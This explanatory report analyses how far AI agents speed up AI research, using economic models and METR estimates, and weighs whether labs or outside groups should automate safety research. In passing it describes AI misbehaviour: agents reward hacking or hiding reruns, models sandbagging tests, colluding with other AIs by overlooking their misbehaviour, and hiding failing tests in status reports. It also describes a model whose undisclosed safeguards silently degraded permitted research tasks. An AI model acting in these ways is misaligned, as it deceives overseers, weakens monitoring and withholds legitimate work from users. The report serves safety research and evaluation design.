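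In one example of this division of labour, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, after a brief prompt. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol found the training configurations, chose the GPUs and launched the script. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. But Sol recovered only 15% of SDPO's gain when it had to come up with the method itself.

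Agents can speed up research considerably without contributing ideas, but checking their work can reduce the gain. Suppose a researcher spends ten days on a project, two choosing the idea and judging the results and eight building and running the experiments. If agents cut the eight days to one, the project takes three days and the researcher works more than three times as fast. If the researcher then needs two extra days to check for hidden reruns and other errors, the project takes five days and the researcher works only twice as fast.

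Some of the researchers behind the two case studies have argued on their blog, AI as Normal Technology, that even a hundredfold speed-up of the parts AI can do might barely raise the overall pace. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* bases this on Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. In the ten-day example, however, a hundredfold speed-up of building and running would make the project almost five times as fast. The gain would be small only if choosing and judging already took up most of the time.

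Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that AI research might accelerate even if AI lacks the abilities they tested, because those abilities may not be what limits the labs' progress. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 is therefore compatible with both case studies.

How hard agents are to supervise therefore matters more to this dispute than whether one can finish a paper alone. This difficulty varied even between the two studies. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them, but the reviewers struggled to work out what the agents had done. In InnovationEval the write-ups were detailed, but a supervisor who trusted them might have put a useless method into the next model.

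## How faster research work becomes faster progress

AI agents multiply the labour that goes into research, while METR's estimate that Anthropic has about doubled its pace refers to progress in the models that research produces. Much of the dispute over acceleration is about how extra labour turns into faster progress, including how much labour a doubled pace requires and whether any amount would be enough if the lab had no more chips for experiments than it had planned.

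### Progress from chips and progress from methods

A model's capability depends roughly on its effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used to train it. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add:

growth in capability = growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a lab's effective compute used to double three times a year, once from training on more chips and twice from better methods. To progress twice as fast, the lab needs six doublings a year. If additional chips still provide only one, better methods must provide five instead of two, so algorithmic progress has to be 2.5 times as fast. If chips and methods had each provided one and a half doublings before, methods would now have to provide four and a half, three times as many.

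Cotra also estimates that methods would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. The calculation applies to Anthropic because METR is confident that training compute there did not start growing faster.

Compute's share of past growth is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects published estimates for the industry. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency range from threefold for pretraining to tenfold for all of training. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year, it supplied about 58% of the growth on the lower efficiency estimate and about 40% on the higher one. The larger compute's share was, the faster methods have to improve to double total growth.

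The equation also assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining methods have improved about 2.5-fold a year for frontier-sized models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements may help only in larger training runs, so automated research might achieve less if training compute stopped growing. But labs may have found methods that suit large runs because those were the runs they were planning. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have a reason to look for methods that don't depend on larger runs.

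### How much labour a doubled pace requires

Finding better methods takes research labour and experiment compute, and AI assistance directly increases only the labour. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) compares this with the Manhattan Project, where physicists who thought twice as fast would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time because they would still have had to wait for the uranium and plutonium.

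The simplest formula for combining two inputs is what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function. If labour and experiment compute count equally, it reads:

pace of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × experiment compute)

Here a value of 1 for either input is the amount the lab would have had without AI's help. Doubling both inputs doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, while doubling only labour raises it by 41%. A lab with no extra experiment compute therefore needs 2.5², or 6.25, times as much labour to make progress 2.5 times as fast, and nine times as much to make it three times as fast.

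In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt gives labour a weight of 0.55 and experiment compute 0.45, rather than weighting them equally. This lowers the required labour uplift to between 5.3 and 7.4.

These figures describe the start of an acceleration, and keeping it going is harder. A lab that moves faster uses up its easy ideas faster, so each new improvement takes more work. Before AI contributed much, hiring and new chips made up for this and kept progress roughly steady. Hiring has not sped up to match the new pace, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to maintain it. If several months of fast progress made each new improvement take 25% more work, sustaining 2.5 times the old pace would take about 3.1 times the old research effort, which would require a labour uplift of almost 10.

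That 25% is only an illustration, but Cotra's own very uncertain estimate of the uplift Anthropic now needs is also about 10. She means that a researcher would live through ten working days for every day that passes outside. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people have to coordinate and can't carry out the successive steps of one project at the same time. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring any number of people.

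Cotra notes that her figure is close to the roughly 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally. The match only weakly supports her figure, because people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up, and slightly different assumptions would have given her a figure far from 12. Her calculation also starts from a full doubling caused by AI, which is more than METR found.

### The uplift implied by METR's estimates

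METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's index scores are rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. AI alone would therefore have raised the pace from 1 to 1.72, since 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72. If compute supplied a third of the old growth, the contribution from methods has risen from 0.67 to 1.39, making it about 2.1 times as large. With equal weights, that requires a labour uplift of about 4.3.

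With all developers' models included, METR's estimate was 1.4. Applying the same 80% gives a pace of 1.32, algorithmic progress 1.48 times as fast as before, and a labour uplift of only about 2.2. Neither calculation allows for ideas getting harder to find, so both uplifts are somewhat too low. Still, METR's published evidence is compatible with an uplift of either two or ten, and a workplace would be very different under each.

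Thomas Kwa of METR estimated the uplift another way, starting from Anthropic's report that its engineers merge eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Kwa (2026) assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI helps with nothing else. A Cobb-Douglas function for code and other work then gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

The overall uplift stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 over a wide range of assumptions about how easily code can replace the rest of the job. If extra code is of little use without extra thought, researchers will move their time from coding to thinking. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made them more than 20 times as fast at coding, which would free a great deal of time for other work. If code can easily replace other work, they will spend most of their day coding, and a coding speed-up of about five is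 enough to explain the eightfold output.

The estimate depends more on how valuable the code is. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI mainly speeds up low-stakes code, and to around 2 if agents also write nearly twice as many lines as a person would for the same function. Researchers may also have agents write things that are barely useful, or spend more time on code because it has become fun. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and notes that some colleagues at METR disagree.

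Under the assumptions above, an uplift of 2.5 would make overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. That is closer to METR's estimate for all developers than to its estimate for Anthropic. But Kwa's figure is for spring 2026, before Anthropic had its autumn models, and excludes any help with work other than coding. If AI made the other half of the job even 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

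Kwa also guesses that research and development would double in speed at an uplift of about 3.5, far below Cotra's 10. Kwa's figure is for doubling only the speed of research, and it doesn't account for new ideas becoming harder to find, whereas Cotra's is for doubling the growth of capability as a whole. If compute supplied a third of the old growth, doubling the speed of research would raise overall progress by only two thirds.

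### If experiments are the bottleneck

In a Cobb-Douglas function, enough labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. Many researchers doubt this is true of their work. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, asked AI researchers what would happen if cognitive labour became abundant. Most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so having many more ideas would mostly lengthen the queue.

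Economists can represent this with a more general formula, a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. It has a substitution parameter that sets how easily one input can replace the other. At 0 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, and lower values make the inputs poorer substitutes. With equal weights and a parameter of −1, the formula is:

pace of algorithmic progress = 1 / (0.5 / research labour + 0.5 / experiment compute)

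As labour grows without limit, the first fraction shrinks towards zero, but the second stays at 0.5 unless the lab gets more chips for experiments. Without more chips, algorithmic progress can't go more than twice as fast. If compute supplied a third of earlier overall progress and algorithms supplied the rest, overall progress can't exceed 1.67 times its old pace (1/3 + 2/3 × 2).

| Labour uplift | Overall pace, Cobb-Douglas | Overall pace, poor substitutes |
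|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.28 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 2.44 | 1.55 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 1.67 |

The two functions give similar answers for a small uplift and very different answers for a large one, so early in an acceleration it is hard to tell from the pace alone which one is closer to the truth.

METR's main estimate implies that AI on its own would have produced a pace of 1.72, just above the ceiling of 1.67 that applies if labour and compute are poor substitutes. This would rule out poor substitution if every assumption were exact, but the assumptions are too rough for such a small gap to be decisive. If compute had supplied a quarter of the old growth instead of a third, the ceiling would be 1.75. At the bottom of METR's confidence interval, a total acceleration of 1.5, AI on its own would have produced a pace of 1.4, which a labour uplift of four produces even when labour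 and compute are poor substitutes. The estimate for all developers would require an uplift of only 2.8.

The measured acceleration is evidence against a stricter bottleneck, in which every experiment needs a fixed amount of labour and a fixed amount of compute. If that were true, extra labour would not speed up a lab that already had the two in balance unless it also added compute.

Anthropic may have given its experiments more compute than it otherwise would have, as Tadepalli argues it had reason to. If so, the required labour uplift is smaller. Under the equal-weights Cobb-Douglas function, for example, a lab with 2.5 times the experiment compute needs a labour uplift of 2.5 rather than 6.25 to make algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, doubling experiment compute raises the ceiling on overall progress from 1.67 to 3.

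The agents also run on chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A chip that is running an agent can't run experiments, so a lab that adds agents without adding chips may make its bottleneck worse.

People who agree on how much AI has sped up a lab so far can still make very different forecasts for next year. Suppose AI has raised a lab's overall pace to 1.4 times its original level. That would take a labour uplift of about 2.6 under Cobb-Douglas, or 4 if inputs are poor substitutes. If better models then multiplied the uplift by another ten, the lab would progress at 3.7 times its original pace under Cobb-Douglas, but only 1.6 times if inputs are poor substitutes.

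Past data have not shown which function is right. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two versions of the CES function to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version indicated that compute and labour were substitutes, and the other that they were complements, each of little use without more of the other. It matters whether experiments must grow with the final models. As a lab adds chips, it can run more and more tests if small models are still good for testing ideas, but it may be able to run no more than before if the tests require near-frontier models.

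### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A lab that doubles its pace might stay at the new speed, fall back, or keep getting faster. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists including staff at METR, study when it would keep getting faster. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as people and chips. This doesn't require full automation, unlike recursive self-improvement as AISI strictly defines it. Full automation wouldn't guarantee it either, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

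The loop has three links. Better methods produce a more capable model, the model adds to research effort, and the added effort produces better methods. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of the links multiply to more than one:

return to research × gain in effort per index point × index points per gain in efficiency > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises for each 1% of extra effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at about 1, because effort and efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. For the last link, they use the relationship between compute and scores on Epoch AI's capability index, which implies that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. For the middle link, each additional point on the index must then raise research effort by more than about 15% (1 / 0.065). Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more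 than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

A rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside Claude Code in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in the spring of 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold uplift over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, compounded, whereas 15% per point would have produced a more than ninefold uplift.

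Even 9% a point is probably too high, because the staff's fourfold figure is likely an overestimate and covers only labour, which is one part of research effort. If labour and experiment compute count equally, quadrupling labour alone doubles research effort, which is a gain of about 4.4% a point. But the gain over the last few points could be much larger than the average over all 16. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

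Forethought argued earlier, in 2025, that the research effort needed to keep improving AI software was probably growing more slowly than the software was improving. If so, the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, even with a fixed amount of compute. That argument is about AI that can do all the work, whereas the 9% describes AI that helps people do it, so both could be right.

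The return to research matters as much as the uplift, and a return of 1 is hard to reconcile with Cotra's estimate. At that return, in the simplest version of the model, a lab whose methods are twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been needs twice the effort to keep up its pace. Algorithmic progress used to triple efficiency every year. Six months at 2.5 times that rate would put a lab's methods about 2.3 times ahead of where they would otherwise have been. With equal weights, the lab would then need a labour uplift of more than 30 to keep going at that speed, far above the 12 that Anthropic's staff report. Either the difficulty of finding new ideas is rising more slowly at Anthropic than the industry-wide figures suggest, or extra experiment compute helped, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

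AI may also run out of the improvements it is good at finding. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks all the apples within its reach and then stops. A test on NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train as quickly as possible, fits this pattern. Agents found speed-ups cheaply at first, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements for roughly $2,500 per 1% of extra speed. A better model would find improvements that current agents can't, so the length of any pause depends on how soon a better model arrives.

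Some improvements also have a natural limit. A kernel that uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast. If AI speeds up only that sort of work, a lab will see a burst of progress and then wait for advances elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. It could look just like the start of a lasting acceleration, especially in an index of tasks with clear answers.

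According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no strong diminishing returns in its redacted assessment of Anthropic. In a METR note on the economics paper they helped write, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham (2026) say that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming and that a long, rapid acceleration remains possible. They call their numerical estimates very loose and a first draft.

### Experiments and records that could settle it

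The most direct test would be for a lab to give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare how much progress they make. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but expect it to be expensive. A lab could reduce the cost by varying how many AI agents each team may use, rather than how many people it has.

They also suggest a cheaper survey, in which managers would estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling is too small a change to distinguish the functions compared above. Twice the labour would raise a team's pace by 41% under Cobb-Douglas and by 33% if labour and compute are poor substitutes, and few managers could tell those apart. Ten times the labour would make the team 3.2 times as fast in the first case and 1.8 times as fast in the second. Managers have less experience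 of such a large change, so their answers would be less reliable, but the two predictions are at least clearly different.

A lab's spending also gives evidence of how well labour and compute substitute for each other in research. A company that spends its research budget well will spend more on the inputs that contribute more to progress. When AI makes labour cheaper, a Cobb-Douglas function implies that researchers and agents together will keep the same share of the budget. If labour and compute are poorer substitutes than this function assumes, a growing share should go to experiments. Epoch AI has estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on final training runs, but Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on what labs spend on running agents for research.

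Better measurements of labour uplift would also help, because both functions can fit the same pace of progress if the uplifts differ. Redwood Research would like an outside party to survey employees who understand each definition of uplift precisely. The survey would be most useful alongside the lab's figures for experiment compute over the same months.

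## The case for leaving this automation to the labs

The case against outside alignment groups putting money and staff into better agents for empirical ML research is that the frontier labs would build them anyway. The labs want such agents more than anyone else, and they have stronger models, more chips and records of real research to build them with. Alignment researchers would benefit from the labs' agents because they run many of the same kinds of experiments as capabilities researchers. The next model would soon surpass most of what an outside group had built, and anything that lasted would help capabilities researchers too.

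Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) applied similar reasoning to AI tools for forecasting and judgement. It advised against projects that more compute will make obsolete or that industry already has huge incentives to pursue. One of its guidelines was to "avoid building stuff that others will build better".

### The labs' motive and advantages

Labs will almost certainly automate ordinary experiments as far as they can, since research agents help to build the next model. They have less reason to automate some kinds of safety research. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* rates the labs' economic incentive to automate each field from 1 to 5. Scalable oversight, which develops ways to supervise AI on work that people struggle to check, gets a 5. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, gets a 4. Research on models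 that people have deliberately trained to misbehave gets a 2, and agent foundations, the abstract theory of goal-directed systems, gets a 1. These ratings are one person's rough guesses, but it is plausible that labs will favour safety work that also improves their products. Commercial pressure may do less to improve AI's conceptual reasoning, for example.

Labs also get the best models first. *Model access for third parties* (Nardo, 2026) uses the term "model access gap" for the difference between the models lab staff can use and those available to outsiders. In late June 2026, outsiders could not buy the strongest internal models at any price. Nardo expects delays to matter more as progress speeds up, and illustrates this with the AI Futures model, a forecast of AI development. In June 2028, a lab's own AI would make its software research 2.8 times as fast, while outsiders with a six-month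 delay would work perhaps 1.5 times as fast. By February 2029, the figures would be 84 times and 3.3 times. Nardo thinks these figures overstate the gap, because outside groups will do work that AI speeds up less than software.

Governments can widen the gap. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to Claude Fable, the first such order to an AI company, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

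Anthropic has also limited what its public models do for other AI developers. Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards that made it less effective at tasks such as building training infrastructure for frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reported that the company agreed to make the safeguards visible after researchers complained. Fable 5 and 5.1 now pass a narrow set of these requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*.

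Most alignment experiments should fall outside those limits. Anthropic expected the original safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to a passage quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026). Researchers who commented on Nardo's post reported different experiences. One said that Fable blocked anything involving pretraining, even on toy models, while another said they had used about two million tokens on experiments with small models without any trouble.

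Outside testers face tighter constraints. Some told Axios that they had only days with a model before its release, rather than weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Researchers often shared a single connection with other testers and soon reached its usage limits. In July 2025, Anthropic's programme for external researchers typically offered only $1,000 in credits, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). By October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $2,000 worth of inference every day.

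Labs can also learn from their own research. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff tell the teams that train its models where Claude falls short in their daily work. The company attributes the remaining obstacles to insufficient context and tools. An outside group could build some of the tools, but it can't supply a lab's internal documents or change how the lab trains its next model.

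These advantages make it likely that a lab will build better research agents for its own staff, but it may keep the best ones private. In that case, an outside tool may still be the best one available to outside researchers, which is one reason some groups want tooling for their own compute.

### Whether alignment research benefits anyway

The labs' agents are easiest to use for alignment when there is a good test of the result, such as a test of honesty. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten alignment failures that benchmarks can measure. The work was done during a fellowship at Anthropic. The best methods significantly reduced the failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities.

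Commercial pressure may also lead companies to solve some problems that look specific to alignment. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith argues that much alignment research resembles ordinary science. Companies that want AI to do science will have to find ways to check its work, and alignment researchers can therefore use those methods too.

The resemblance has limits. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. They warn that automating it could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even if the agents were not trying to sabotage the work. Carlsmith also thinks that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate.

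Alignment research could therefore gain from the labs' agents and still fall further behind capabilities research. To close that gap, an outside group would have to improve something the labs' agents do badly. Building another general-purpose agent would not be enough, because that agent would have the same difficulty with fuzzy tasks.

### How long an outside tool stays useful

Hobbhahn concedes in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* that almost all the preparation will eventually be "bitter-lessoned". The bitter lesson is that general methods that use more computation tend to beat methods built on human knowledge. A group might spend months teaching an agent how to recover from failed training runs, and then a later model might do it without the instructions.

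Some evidence suggests that this can happen quickly. Weco AI's automated system overtook the staff's own research agent in eight days. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from around $150 in early July 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. Willison (2026) guesses that the rise began when staff got the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, early access to a new model greatly changed how OpenAI's researchers worked within weeks, though higher prices could account for some of the extra spending.

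But Hobbhahn expects the preparation to become obsolete when AI matches top human safety researchers, which may happen later than the next release. In the meantime, he wants safety work to have a head start of months or years. Forethought adds that people who build short-lived tools may learn skills that help them improve later models faster.

The amount of work a head start adds depends on how long the head start lasts and how much the tool helps. If a tool tripled the pace of safety research for three months, researchers would do nine months' work in that time, six months' more than they would have done without it. A tool that only slightly improved ordinary experiments would add much less.

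### A tool that makes experiments 5% faster

Suppose safety researchers would make 20 units of progress in a year and capabilities researchers would make 100 (these numbers are invented). Both groups' progress depends on how fast they can run experiments. An outside organisation builds a tool that makes experiments 5% faster.

| Who uses the tool | Safety progress | Capabilities progress | Safety per 100 of capabilities |
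|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 100 | 20.0 |
| Everyone, all year | 21 | 105 | 20.0 |
| Only safety groups, all year | 21 | 100 | 21.0 |
| Safety groups all year, everyone else after three months | 21 | 103.75 | 20.2 |

If everyone uses the tool, the ratio of safety to capabilities progress does not change. If only safety groups use it, the ratio rises by 5%, but only until the labs match the tool.

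In the last row, the labs build their own version after three months and let all their researchers use it. Suppose they would have done so anyway, and safety groups would also have had access. Without the outside tool, safety researchers would then have made 20.75 units of progress instead of 21, so the outside organisation has added a quarter of a unit, or about four and a half days of safety research.

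Chan and colleagues pointed out that institutions have less time to prepare even when the ratio of safety work to capabilities progress stays the same. Suppose 100 units of capabilities progress would produce a dangerous model. If everyone has the tool from the start, that model arrives about 17 days sooner, although safety researchers have still done 20 units of work by then.

The ratio can also fall. Suppose experiments take up half of a safety researcher's time but 80% of a capabilities researcher's, and the tool speeds up only the experiments. Safety research then gets about 2.4% faster and capabilities research about 4% faster, so the ratio falls by about 1.5%. This would be a reason to worry about general-purpose tools if alignment work requires more thinking than capabilities work does, and experiments can't replace that thinking.

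A specialised tool may help safety research more than capabilities research. For example, a collection of realistic cases for testing monitors helps people who build monitors much more than people who are trying to make training cheaper. The claim that every lasting tool will help capabilities researchers equally is therefore too strong. It is most convincing for tools that write code, launch jobs and tabulate results.

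### Redundant effort and harmful effort

People may oppose outside work on ML empirics because they think it is redundant or harmful. Redundant work uses money and staff time that could have gone to something else, and leaves research about where it would have been anyway. Work could be harmful if, for example, it brought dangerous models closer without a matching gain in safety.

An outside tool is redundant if something at least as good will soon be available to the safety researchers who would use it. The labs' motive and their private models and records make this more likely, but they aren't necessary. A better public model could make the tool obsolete even if no lab had tried to replace it. Whether capabilities researchers would have used the tool doesn't matter either. But if alignment research needed quite different skills, the labs' agents might not be an adequate substitute, and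 the argument would fail.

A tool can do harm by speeding up capabilities only if capabilities researchers use it and gain something they would not otherwise have had so soon. The more redundant it is at a lab, the less harm it can do there. If a lab would have built the same tool three months later, an outside group can give the lab's capabilities researchers at most a three-month head start, which in the 5% example brings capabilities forward by about four and a half days. Someone who believes that labs will quickly match any outside tool can call the effort wasteful, but can't also claim that it will greatly speed up those labs.

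If an outside group published an agent as good as those that Anthropic and OpenAI already use internally, neither company would gain much, but a developer a year behind might save months. Anthropic gave a similar reason for limiting Fable 5, saying it was concerned about "accelerating other AI developers" that might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Publishing a general research agent could therefore do harm, and sharing it only with selected safety groups would carry less risk.

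Critics of Anthropic's limits saw other dangers in keeping research automation inside the labs. Lambert, in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, argued that science can't advance within a single institution, because independent researchers have to evaluate its ideas. He wanted Anthropic to give academics and nonprofit staff access without the safeguards. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, went further, proposing in remarks quoted by Fortune that the lab with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could. He sees the leading lab's own use as the main source of acceleration, so his proposal reverses the usual advice to leave automation to the labs.

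### Which alignment work Africa would fund

Africa's note, dated March 14, 2026, is more about wasting money and staff time than about the danger of speeding up capabilities. He wrote it for a team that does alignment research and advises on funding it. He expects AI to automate a task sooner when people can specify it well and check the result easily, feedback comes quickly, training data is plentiful, and the task draws on few fields. He uses these properties to divide alignment work into four categories.

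Specified execution means carrying out a clear plan, such as implementing a published method or running a standard set of tests on a new model. Africa expected that within 6 to 12 months, AI would almost fully automate this for most tasks relevant to alignment.

Open-ended technical work extends known methods to new problems, such as designing a new test for sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) or working out what a pattern inside a model represents. Africa gave no single date for automating this work, but he saw no sign that progress would soon stall. If METR's recent trend continued, by mid-2027 AI could do open-ended empirical projects lasting about a week, though not a full research cycle. He tentatively expected well-scoped mathematics and theory to lag empirical machine learning by 6 to 12 months.

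Formalisation turns a vague concern into a precise question. For example, a researcher might try to define "deceptive alignment" exactly enough to write a test and be confident that it measures the right thing. Africa expected AI to make people perhaps twice as productive at this by suggesting definitions for them to judge, and he expected no larger change within 18 months. He considered formalisation the main bottleneck because his team had written in three of its five research agendas that it had not yet found the right precise questions.

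Strategic judgement covers decisions such as which research directions to pursue and how much the evidence justifies trusting a model. Africa thought this would probably be the last category AI automates, and did not expect substantial automation within 18 months.

He concluded that funders should stop paying people to carry out work that is already specified, and should instead support open-ended technical work and formalisation. He also concluded that his own team should concentrate on formalisation and judgement. He reasoned that as execution gets cheaper, people who can choose good questions become more valuable because each of them can direct many more experiments.

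But Africa wanted his own team to build tools that would take over the execution of specified tasks, and to invest in research infrastructure to help senior researchers direct more work. His forecast is a reason not to hire people to run routine experiments by hand. It supports leaving the labs to build the tools only if the labs' versions will be good enough for outside groups and available to them.

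### Which forecasts can now be checked

Africa expected the near-full automation of specified execution to arrive between September 2026 and March 2027. The automated research intern that OpenAI says it has built is close to what he described. In October, however, the company's agents still failed or needed help on more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to eight hours. Those tasks include all kinds of delegated work, so success on well-specified ones may be higher. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also needed little technical help to run their experiments. As of December, the forecast looks roughly right about how much execution AI can do, but too optimistic if "near-fully automated" means people no longer have to step in.

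Africa also forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. Starting from 14.5 hours, he projected a horizon of about 1.25 days by October 2026 if it doubled every 210 days, and about two days if it doubled every 129. The arithmetic works only if a day means 24 hours of work, so the two-day figure, his middle forecast, equals six eight-hour working days. OpenAI's agents had a success rate below 50% even on tasks of two to four hours. That doesn't refute the forecast, because METR uses different tasks, which a computer can usually score. But it shows that a lab can't delegate a week of ordinary research to a model just because the model has a long horizon on such tests.

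The expected lag in mathematics now looks doubtful, given the October results from OpenAI's internal model. Africa's own figures already contained a hint of this. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark that includes research-level problems, had risen from about 10% to 37.5% in a few months.

His forecasts for formalisation and strategic judgement run until September 2027. He knew of no good benchmark for formalisation, so that forecast will be hard to check even then. The early evidence on judgement is mixed. OpenAI's researchers say Codex contributed to some key insights, but they still set the priorities themselves and criticise its judgement.

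## The case for automating safety research outside the labs

People who want outside groups to automate safety research can accept that the labs will build the best general research agents, but they argue that someone still has to apply those agents to safety. This requires test environments, scoring methods and clearly specified projects, none of which come with a more capable model. An outside group can prepare them in advance and use them with each new model, whichever company trained it.

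### Why start early

Hobbhahn argued in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025) that AI will eventually have to do much of the safety work, because labs will automate capabilities research, safety research is already neglected by comparison, and people will struggle to keep superhuman AI safe without help from AI. He thinks a period of three months to three years might largely determine how well AI turns out for humanity.

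Hobbhahn calls it a bad plan for a lab to wait until it has an AI that can replace a top researcher and then tell it to solve alignment. The lab would first need good reason to trust the AI, and "solve alignment" is too vague to be a useful instruction. The AI might also propose plans so complicated that people couldn't tell the good ones from the bad unless they had already worked out how to judge them.

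Waiting would also waste the help that earlier models could give, since AI can probably help write tests well before it can help identify the dangers that need testing. Some preparation is slow however good the AI is. Improving physical security can take months or years, and a safety method that needs a large training run also needs managers willing to give up the chips.

### Agents that build tests

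Hobbhahn would start by automating procedures that people have already designed, such as writing evals, which test what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Models already write simple question-and-answer evals, and he proposes four further steps. To illustrate these, suppose researchers want to know whether a coding model hides its failures when a deadline is close.

In the first step, an automated pipeline builds a whole scenario instead of a question. It might create a small software project, a test that can't pass, and a message from a manager who wants the work by noon. The model under test works on the project, and a program checks whether its status report mentions the failing test. Hobbhahn suggests a similar design for testing monitors, in which the model does a complex task but a simple check afterwards is enough to tell what it did, such as whether a file contains a certain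 phrase.

Researchers then give the builder more of their expertise by showing it good evals, letting it search a library of them, or fine-tuning it on them. It might learn, for example, that an overdramatic message from the manager reveals to the model that it is being tested.

In the third step, agents take over most of the design. People describe the danger in general terms, and the agents continuously build and improve scenarios to match. Hobbhahn imagines a million complex scenarios on a server, with a "colony of eval agents" working on them. In the fourth step, the agents also work out which dangers to test for.

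He thinks this skill is narrow enough that specialised eval builders could arrive at least one model generation before AI can automate AI research as a whole. A builder can be weaker than the model it tests if the eval measures tendencies. Evals of ability are harder to build, because the builder may have to set problems it can't solve.

When a new model comes out, researchers would add it to this system in a fixed series of steps. They first check that it isn't sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), since sandbagging could make all the later results worthless. Next they check whether it would collude with another AI by overlooking its misbehaviour. If it passes, they can use it as a trusted monitor. Otherwise they need to show that a smaller model they already trust can monitor it. They then run evals for severe misalignment.

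The new model must pass these checks before it takes over building evals, attacking other models to find their weaknesses and testing computer security, with a trusted monitor watching it. Safety work then improves as soon as the model passes, much as coding tools such as Cursor improve on the day a new model is released.

### A $2.5 million research organisation

Hobbhahn suggests that funders pay for small organisations, each devoted to automating one safety idea. His example has a budget of $2.5 million, with $1 million for staff, $1.1 million for experiment compute and $400,000 for a final test of whether the method improves with scale. In the final test, the organisation runs the method repeatedly and doubles the spending each time. The last six runs cost about $6,300, $12,500, $25,000, $50,000, $100,000 and $200,000.

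Suppose the idea is a way of training monitors, and the monitor misses 20% of attacks after the $12,500 run. If each doubling of spending cuts the miss rate by a fifth, the monitor will miss about 8% after the $200,000 run. Three more doublings, to $1.6 million, should lower the rate to about 4%. The funder would pay for larger runs if the results showed a trend like this; otherwise the organisation would close or try again with a similar budget.

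The test keeps the funder from paying for a large run without evidence, but how informative a smooth trend is depends on the quality of the score. Hobbhahn considers the shortage of varied, realistic test environments the biggest obstacle to good monitors. A monitor could keep improving on artificial attacks and still miss real ones.

### Which research AI will speed up first

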